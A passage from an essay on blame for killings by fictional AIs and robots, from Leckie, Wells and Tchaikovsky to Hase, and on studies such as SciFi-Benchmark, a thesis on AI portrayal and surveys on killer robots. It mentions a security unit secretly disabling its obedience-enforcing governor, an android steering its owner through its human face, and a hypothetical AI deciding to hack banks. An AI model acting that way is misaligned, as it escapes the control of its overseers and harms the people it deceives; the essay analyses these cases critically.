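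Mianaai also has special access to the minds of ships and can force them to obey. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that such power over someone doesn't always excuse what they do. If a man shoots his rival because he wants to, he is to blame even if a device in his brain, which never switched on, would have made him do it had he hesitated. For Frankfurt, blame depends on why the man acted. The ship, unlike the man, had no wish to do harm and shot Awn because its makers had built it to obey, so Frankfurt's argument doesn't show that the ship is to blame.

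The ship understood exactly what it was doing, but it had at best a slight chance of doing otherwise. It therefore deserves some blame, though much less than Mianaai, who gave the order, and probably less than Awn deserved for the deaths in the temple. Awn could refuse an order, as she showed later when she refused one and was killed for it.

Breq judges herself more harshly. She tells the story in the first person, using the same "I" for shooting the lieutenant and for mourning her. She may partly feel what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels worse than a bystander does, and people would think it strange if he didn't, but his regret doesn't prove that he is guilty.

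Leckie has another reason to let Breq blame herself. The Radch treats ships as equipment. If Breq pleaded that she was only Mianaai's weapon, she would be accepting the empire's account of her, and a weapon can have no grievance against the person who fires it. Admitting to the killing gives Breq the standing to accuse Mianaai, who remains responsible as the commander. Breq then makes the accusation in person, armed with a gun.

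No court tries Breq for the killing. At the end, one faction of Mianaai makes her a citizen and gives her a ship to command, which is a strange reward for a killer and a revealing choice by the ruler. The person with the best claim against everybody is the prisoner whose body Breq still uses, and who can't accuse anyone.

### Fifty-seven dead at the mine

Unlike Breq, who knows what she did, the narrator of Martha Wells's *Artificial Condition* (2018), the second of the Murderbot Diaries, has to investigate itself. It is a security unit, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that used to belong to a company that insures expeditions and rents them equipment. Like others of its kind, it has a governor module that enforces obedience by causing pain, but it has secretly disabled its own. It privately calls itself Murderbot because it once killed 57 people at a mine called Ganaka Pit.

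The company wiped Murderbot's records of the massacre, but scraps of memory survived in its human tissue. Murderbot can't tell from them what happened first. It may be a mass murderer who disabled its governor module and then killed its clients. Or it may be something like a victim, if the module failed and made it kill them, and it disabled the module afterwards so that nothing could make it do that again.

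Murderbot travels to the abandoned mine posing as a human security consultant and finds a record left by the mine's ComfortUnits, which are sex robots. A rival mining operation had sabotaged the mine with malicious software that spread to the security units, which began killing everyone. The ComfortUnits, which weren't built for fighting, tried to stop them and died.

On this evidence, Murderbot had no control over what it did, so it caused the deaths but is not to blame for them. The saboteurs deserve a great deal of blame, because even if they meant only to wreck some machinery, they should have expected that interfering with the software of a mine full of armed robots could kill people.

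The rival stood to gain from closing the mine, and the company also acted in its own interest. A security unit is expensive, so instead of scrapping this one, the company erased its memory and rented it out again to clients who knew nothing about Ganaka Pit. This was a separate wrong, committed calmly and after the fact. It removed a witness and the only evidence that could have cleared the accused, so Murderbot, which had chosen its name based on an incomplete record, wondered for years whether it was a monster.

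The ComfortUnits bear on whether machines can deserve blame. They were built for the same work as Mika and Dolly, and they died trying to save people, which makes it natural to admire them. But admiration requires much the same conditions as blame, since there would be nothing to admire if they had no idea what they were doing and could not have held back. A reader who thinks the ComfortUnits were brave can't consistently say that no robot could be a murderer.

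Murderbot is acquitted, but with its governor module disabled, it can no longer blame anyone else for what it does. It spends much of the book protecting three young clients whom it could easily abandon, and if it did, that would be its own fault.

### The valet who could find no motive

In Adrian Tchaikovsky's novel *Service Model* (2024), a robot valet named Charles notices red stains where he has been during his morning duties and works out that he cut his master's throat while shaving him. He doesn't remember being ordered to do it, quarrelling with his master or deciding to kill him. He reports the killing himself and goes to Diagnostics, hoping somebody there will find the fault, but finds a queue of defective robots that has stopped moving.

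Since he no longer has a master, he also loses his name and becomes Uncharles. He meets a ragged figure called the Wonk, who believes that a "Protagonist Virus" gives robots free will. The Wonk thinks Uncharles killed his master because he had become a person and wanted to be free, and would be delighted if this were true. Uncharles denies it politely and at length. He wants nothing except another household to serve.

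Uncharles's denials that he has feelings are no better as evidence than Mika's insistence that she is real. Manufacturers have a reason to build companions that claim feelings and valets that deny them. Uncharles keeps noticing that he would prefer one course to another and then explaining that this isn't a preference, and Tchaikovsky gets much of his comedy from the contradiction. Readers may end up trusting neither robot's account of itself and looking instead at what each one does.

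The Wonk is disappointed to learn that no virus had set Uncharles free. The cause was a machine built to administer justice, which calls itself God and has passed judgement on humanity. Uncharles was more the instrument of the killing than the murderer. The explanation clears him of blame but takes away the one act that might have shown he had a will of his own, and he is left to show it in less dramatic ways.

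By this point the valet's motive seems rather unimportant, since it would explain only the death of one man in a shaving chair. Human society has collapsed all around the manor, through neglect and greed as well as by design, and the collapse has killed far more people.

### A machine that asks for an owner

Satoshi Hase's Japanese novel *Beatless* (2012) is set in 2105. When hijacked machines attack Arato Endo, a seventeen-year-old schoolboy, an android named Lacia offers to save him if he will become her owner. She explains that she is a tool without a heart, and that a tool can't take responsibility for what it does. She needs a human to take it for her, and Arato agrees.

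There can be no responsibility gap here, at least on paper, because everybody knows who will answer for Lacia before she acts. The law similarly makes owners pay for their dogs' bites, and that rule works fairly well because owners can keep their dogs on a lead.

Arato can't, because Lacia turns out to be one of the most powerful intelligences in the world, and he has little idea what she is planning or how to check it. His consent is also doubtful, because he gives it while his life is in danger, to a machine that looks like a beautiful girl. Hase's characters use the term "analog hack" for the way machines with human faces steer the people who look at them. Simms accused Rivera of falling for the same trick.

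Arato can take on liability and accountability by agreeing to them, but agreement doesn't make anyone blameworthy. If Lacia did something terrible that he couldn't have foreseen or prevented, he would be a moral crumple zone, even though he had agreed to the role.

One advantage of the arrangement is that somebody who knows he must answer for a machine has a reason to ask it what it is doing, and Arato does ask. Mika's owner could tell himself that nothing he did to her counted. Lacia's bargain makes that harder because it binds a particular person to care about the consequences. The bargain would be better if it bound a party like the firm that built her, with the money to pay for damage and engineers who might understand her answers.

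### Whether a guilty machine lets its makers go

Deborah Johnson worried that treating computers as moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them. A robot has no money, so a widow who wins a case against it gets nothing. A company would benefit if it could blame a robot it had made, switch it off in public, and replace it the following week.

A counterargument is that denying a machine's guilt can also do harm if the machine is a person. Simms destroys Mika without a hearing, just as Charlie destroys Adam in *Machines Like Me*. If Mika could suffer and reason, then calling her a malfunction was the first step in killing her.

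Neither side has to win outright, because one party's guilt doesn't cancel another's. A woman who hires an assassin is still guilty even though the assassin is too, and Breq can blame herself for Awn's death while hunting the ruler who ordered it. The worry is that makers will escape blame because people often stop looking once they have found a culprit. But people can stop just as early after deciding that the machine was only a machine, and then nobody may be held responsible. In an answer published by Stanford CIS, Calo expects that today's robots won't be held legally responsible and thinks the interesting question is whether anyone will be. He says the law will struggle when a robot causes a truly unexpected harm.

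In these stories, the manufacturers are not the ones who want the machine found guilty. Simms could have blamed Mika and left. Instead she destroys her, because the company has no right to sell a robot that can commit murder. Real firms might prefer to sell a machine as a product and then argue in court that it is an independent agent. A sensible rule would make a company give up ownership of any machine that it says acted for its own reasons, and few companies would then try that defence.

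Someone still has to decide what to do with a Mika while nobody knows whether she is a person. Suppose Rivera thought there was only one chance in ten that she was. Keeping her intact for a month would mean some storage and a little embarrassment for the company, while letting Simms use the screwdriver would carry a ten per cent chance of being party to a killing. The claim against Executive Pleasures could go ahead in the meantime, and would benefit from having the evidence preserved.

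This caution has drawbacks. If courts spared every machine that pleaded for its life, manufacturers could build machines that pleaded well, and dangerous machines might stay in storage for years while lawyers argued. But storage is reversible. Rivera could have locked Mika in an evidence room or a cell, whichever he thought was right, and changed his mind later.

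## How typical these stories are and whether they influence readers

Mika and Dolly must each explain an owner's death, but nobody can tell from two stories, or even thirty, how often fictional robots kill people. It is also unclear whether reading about Mika changes how people judge real robots or the companies that sell them. Walton interpreted selected stories, but other researchers have counted plots and words, and a few have run experiments with members of the public.

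### Six works out of 824

In *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, of Google DeepMind and Princeton University, tested AI models on hard cases from science fiction. They found that only 21.2 per cent of the fictional machines' decisions matched what people wanted. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, matched people's judgements 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when given a "constitution", a written list of rules to apply.

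The researchers produced these figures in five steps:

1. A language model listed works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The list came to 824 titles.
2. The model recalled the moments of decision in each work from its training, without access to the text.
3. For each moment it generated a question describing the situation, along with what the machine did and some better and worse alternatives. This gave 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.
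4. Three people labelled the answers to 51 of the questions, 264 answers in all.
5. The researchers took the 189 answers on which all three people agreed as the standard for their main results.

The 824 titles include films, television series and 95 science books. The 51 questions come from only six works: *2001*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (in which robots wipe out humanity) and *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence* is a work of philosophy by Nick Bostrom, and its machine that turns everything into paperclips is a thought experiment. The 21.2 per cent therefore covers six titles, four of them about machines that kill or might kill on a large scale or in space.

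The 21.2 per cent figure is probably also based on very few decisions. If each question contains one decision by the original machine, there were at most 51 decisions, and 7 out of 33 is the only possible fraction that rounds to 21.2 per cent. One more acceptable decision among those 33 would have raised the figure to 24 per cent.

The comparison with the language model is looser than it looks, because the researchers scored HAL on what he did but scored Gemini on whether it sorted a list of possible actions into good and bad as people had. Someone who can identify the cruel option in a questionnaire may still act cruelly. Gemini also had an advantage over HAL because it already had information about how these stories end. The researchers removed the characters' names but concede that some questions may still be recognisable.

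The jump from 79.4 to 95.8 per cent has another explanation besides the rules. The researchers asked the model whether an answer was desirable when it had no constitution, and whether the answer broke the constitution when it had one. They admit that the second question is usually more straightforward. The single sentence "Do what is best for humanity" gives a model almost no guidance, yet it raised agreement to 91.0 per cent, so most of the gain may come from the change of question.

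Asimov's Three Laws also scored 91.0 per cent, and the 95.8 per cent in the main table is for a version of them that a model had amended once. When the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad, agreement fell to 45.0 per cent under the amended version and 70.9 per cent under Asimov's own wording. The constitution that held up best, at 92.3 per cent, had 128 rules from the science-fiction material, amended ten times. It is more than 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, so few people would read it closely enough to find a mistake.

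Some of the plots are also wrong. In the question about *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet prepares a nuclear strike to protect the planet. The researchers point out that in the film it attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. They argue that an invented dilemma tests a model as well as an accurate one, which is fair for their purpose. But the error matters to anyone studying fiction, because a machine that kills to save itself deserves a different verdict from one that kills out of misguided benevolence.

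The question about *2001* follows the film rather than the novel, with the ship bound for Jupiter and an astronaut outside in a pod. In the full version of the question, HAL explains that he must protect a secret objective, but he doesn't mention that anyone ordered him to keep it secret. The question leaves out the officials in Washington, so the three people who labelled the answers could judge only the computer.

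### The reasons a model gave for bad decisions

A second part of the project comes closer to showing what is typical. A language model tagged the reasons for machines' bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common tags were misinterpreting directives (14.8 per cent), adding up benefits and harms in a utilitarian calculation (14.6 per cent), and having conflicting goals (11.9 per cent). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent and lack of empathy for only 0.5 per cent.

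If those proportions are roughly right, the stories here are fairly ordinary in at least one way. The watchbirds stretch their instructions, Felipe does a calculation, and HAL has two conflicting orders. But the same model recalled the moments and chose their tags, so if it got a plot wrong, the tag would fit the mistaken version. Its recall is also presumably much better for *The Terminator* than for a magazine short story.

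The ten most common tags all describe something wrong with the machine's goals or reasoning, and none covers a bad order, a skipped test or a company that cut costs. "Runaround" would fit under conflicting goals, but the count would omit Donovan's careless order and the missing field tests. Finding out how often writers blame the maker would require tagging the stories again with different tags.

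Sermanet and colleagues conclude from their results that fiction's usual failure, a machine that misreads its instructions, doesn't match how modern AI behaves. This goes further than their evidence, because their model recognised bad plans that somebody had already written out for it. Macintyre would also have recognised a plan to starve the country as bad, but he still thought his definition of murder was foolproof.

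The 21.2 per cent figure shows that people dislike most of what the machines do in a few famous works. This is unsurprising, because the model listed only works that involve a moral decision, which left out robots that do routine work without incident. The researchers also note that writers need to hold an audience. The figure can't show what share of fictional machines are dangerous or who made them dangerous.

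### Counting words for help and doom

Beentjes (2023) worked from the texts themselves in *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. She started with Cave and Dihal's list of 300 works about intelligent machines, took the fiction from her period that she could get through the Internet Archive, and added a few books of her own. Her sample of 39 books is small for 65 years and depended largely on which books were available.

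She wanted to measure only sentences about AI, so she used a program that hid a noun and predicted other words that could fill the gap. For the invented sentence "The robot sighed", the predictions might include "man" or "dog". If any prediction was a living thing, she counted the sentence. The method included far too many irrelevant sentences, such as "Eighteen and a half," a girl's remark about a prince's age in the novel *Cinder*.

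Beentjes then made two lists of about 70 words each, one for help ("benefit", "support") and one for doom ("destroy", "obliterate"). Help words made up at least 0.10 per cent of all words in 27 of the 39 books. Doom words reached that level in only two books, and their highest share was 0.12 per cent. A share of 0.10 per cent is one word in a thousand, though she takes it to be about one in a hundred.

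She checked the help words in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer keeps five people alive to torture them. The program had found four, and none of them refers to the computer helping anybody. One character begs others to "help him", the air is "expanding", a punishment would never "serve" to lessen the computer's hatred, and a monstrous bird's neck is "supporting" its head.

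One of the two books with the highest help scores, at 0.20 per cent, is *The Humanoid Touch*, Jack Williamson's later novel about the machines from "With Folded Hands". Beentjes quotes a line from it about robots "invented to serve and guard mankind". A word count scores the line as positive, but readers who remember what the humanoids did to Sledge's brain will recognise it as a threat.

The comparison also has no baseline. People in most novels probably help and support each other more often than they obliterate things, so the same gap might appear in books with no machines in them. Running the two lists on 39 love stories from the same years would have shown whether the machines made any difference.

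Beentjes also read some sentences herself, checking whether machines moved or talked as if alive and whether they showed feelings. She found signs of life in eight of ten sentences from Iain Banks's *The Player of Games*, and feelings in two. She then took one sentence from each of ten other books and found signs of life in five. Her judgements aren't quite consistent, since she counts small machines that "moved" in Banks's book as lively, but not a robot crab that "moved toward them" in *Neuromancer*. She acknowledges most of these problems and offers the thesis as a starting point, and it should be used as one.

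### Fictional killers and real deaths

Tuovinen's *Death by AI*, a paper for a 2025 conference on technology ethics, begins by contrasting science-fiction machines that turn on people with real ones, which have no intentions and so can't be hostile. It compares 84 academic papers with the fatal or nearly fatal incidents in three public databases. It doesn't measure the fiction, so it can't show how far the stories depart from reality, but readers can make their own comparison between the stories and those incidents.

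The largest group, with more than 50 incidents, involves robots, though many of these ran on ordinary programming or remote control. Well over 30 incidents were fatal accidents with self-driving vehicles, mostly Teslas, and often nobody could say whether Autopilot was on. About 15 involved weapons or other military systems. In almost all of those, a person decided to attack, with possible exceptions in Libya and Ukraine. So drones like Azrael and Felipe's have few counterparts in these records, while Kyra's father has many.

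Other deaths followed undramatic decisions. One system ranked patients for liver transplants, another set staffing levels in a care home, and a third misjudged the danger to a Spanish woman who was later murdered. These cases most resemble Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue", the oldest of the stories here about automated paperwork. Some people died after following a navigation app's directions, and families or investigators suspected that chatbots had driven two people to suicide.

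The academic papers on self-driving cars focus on whom a car should sacrifice in a crash, while the incident reports are mostly about safety and liability, including how a driver can take over in time. "The Black Widow Case" resembles the papers, and *Culpability* resembles the reports. The reports' focus gives some support to Doctorow's claim that the trolley problem is largely irrelevant to cars.

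Tuovinen, who sorted the incidents alone, calls the findings tentative. The searches date from spring 2025, so later incidents are missing. Databases that depend on public submissions and news reports are also more likely to record a Tesla fire than a bad ranking in a hospital, so the true share of undramatic deaths could be higher.

### Fear of killer robots

A story may make a reader more afraid of machines without changing whom he blames when one kills. Someone who dreads armed drones can still hold the general responsible, for example. Experiments on attitudes toward machines therefore don't show whether stories change readers' views about blame.

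Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using film monsters to scare the public. In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment, which they summarised for Good Authority, that asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of such weapons. Only some versions of the question used the name "killer robots". The survey also listed hit films and television series and asked people which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the weapons question, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half afterwards.

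Neither the name nor the order of the questions made a significant difference. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that opposition didn't depend on the name, though she thought the name affected media coverage. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and more so if they had just answered questions about films. This applied only to the keenest fans. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

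That is good evidence against the claim that two frightening words produced the public's opposition, but weaker evidence that stories have no effect. In a simple comparison between two groups of 500, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance, so a small effect might have gone unnoticed. Young and Carpenter also didn't decide who watched what. The fans may have learned their suspicion from films, or suspicious people may enjoy films about murderous robots. The questions were also about stories on screen, and a viewer of *The Terminator* hears less argument than a reader of "Malak" gets.

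Readers usually choose their own stories, but experimenters can avoid that problem by assigning them. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris did this with dystopian fiction in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). Across three experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not make people trust politics less, as many had assumed they would. The experiments weren't about machines, but they show that fiction can change which acts people think are justified even when it doesn't change the attitude it was expected to change.

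*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a survey experiment across several countries, points out that most experiments on autonomous weapons have also used American respondents. Many of these experiments described the targets as terrorists, which may have increased support for the weapons. Results from Americans who grew up with Hollywood robots may not apply to readers of Lem in Poland or Hase in Japan.

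A story might also matter by reaching a few influential people, an effect that a public survey would hardly detect. Carpenter looked for such links in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* by interviewing leading figures in the campaign against the weapons and attending its events. Such interviews can reveal which stories campaigners have in mind, but a campaigner who quotes Asimov might have opposed the weapons anyway.

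### Who gets the blame for a painting

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate, and announced that an artificial intelligence had created it. A French art collective had chosen, printed and sold the picture. The code came largely from a nineteen-year-old named Robbie Barrat, who got none of the money. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses the case to test whether the way people describe a machine changes how they judge the people involved.

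Participants read a short account of how such a picture is made. For some, the account ended with a prestigious sale, and for others with a fine for breaking copyright. In the first study, people who thought of the AI as more humanlike gave it more responsibility, with an average score of 4.75 against 3.03 for the rest. That might only mean that some people tend to give high ratings for both humanlikeness and responsibility.

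In the second study, Epstein and colleagues described the machine to some participants as a tool that an artist used, and to others as an AI artist with something like a mind of its own. Participants who read the second description held the machine and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the artist less. There was no clear change for the curator who chose the picture, or for the crowd whose work had gone into the training data. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, those who had read about an AI artist assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist.

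These results support half of Deborah Johnson's worry that blaming the machine shields the people behind it. If the artist corresponds to a machine's user and the technologist to its designer, then describing the machine as an agent led people to hold the user less responsible and the designer more. Holly Simms's wish that Detective Rivera not think of Mika as a person may therefore have served her company's interests.

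The shifts were modest, though, and the worst outcome was a fine over a picture. People might reason differently about a death. Epstein and colleagues cite one experiment by Gill with higher stakes. Its participants thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, because they held the car responsible.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that varied what the AI does rather than what the writer calls it. In one condition, an AI tells a person to make money, and the person independently decides to hack banks. In another, a person tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack banks. In both, participants blamed whoever did the hacking more than whoever had asked for the money. A later experiment added the company that developed the AI to the scenario.

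If readers of fiction judge the same way, writers will struggle to make them blame someone who only set a goal. This may help explain why HAL is much more famous than the officials who gave him his orders. It also suggests that Watts has a hard task in "Malak", where he includes every override so that nobody can overlook the people at the base.

A machine can also be described as something between a tool and an agent. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a 2026 article on AI art, discusses the machine as a collaborator, with the human still directing the work and remaining the person mainly responsible for it. Another experiment would be needed to test whether the public sees a collaborator's share of responsibility the same way.

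All these participants read a paragraph or two written for the experiments. A closer test would use the fiction itself. One group could read "STET" as Gailey wrote it, and another could read only the textbook paragraph that the editor likes, which leaves out who ran the training. Both groups would then divide the blame for the deaths among the car, the programmers, Toyota, the lawmakers and the public. If the results from the painting carry over, Anna's calling the car a murderer would lead readers to put more blame on the people who built it, although a reader might expect it to let Toyota off.
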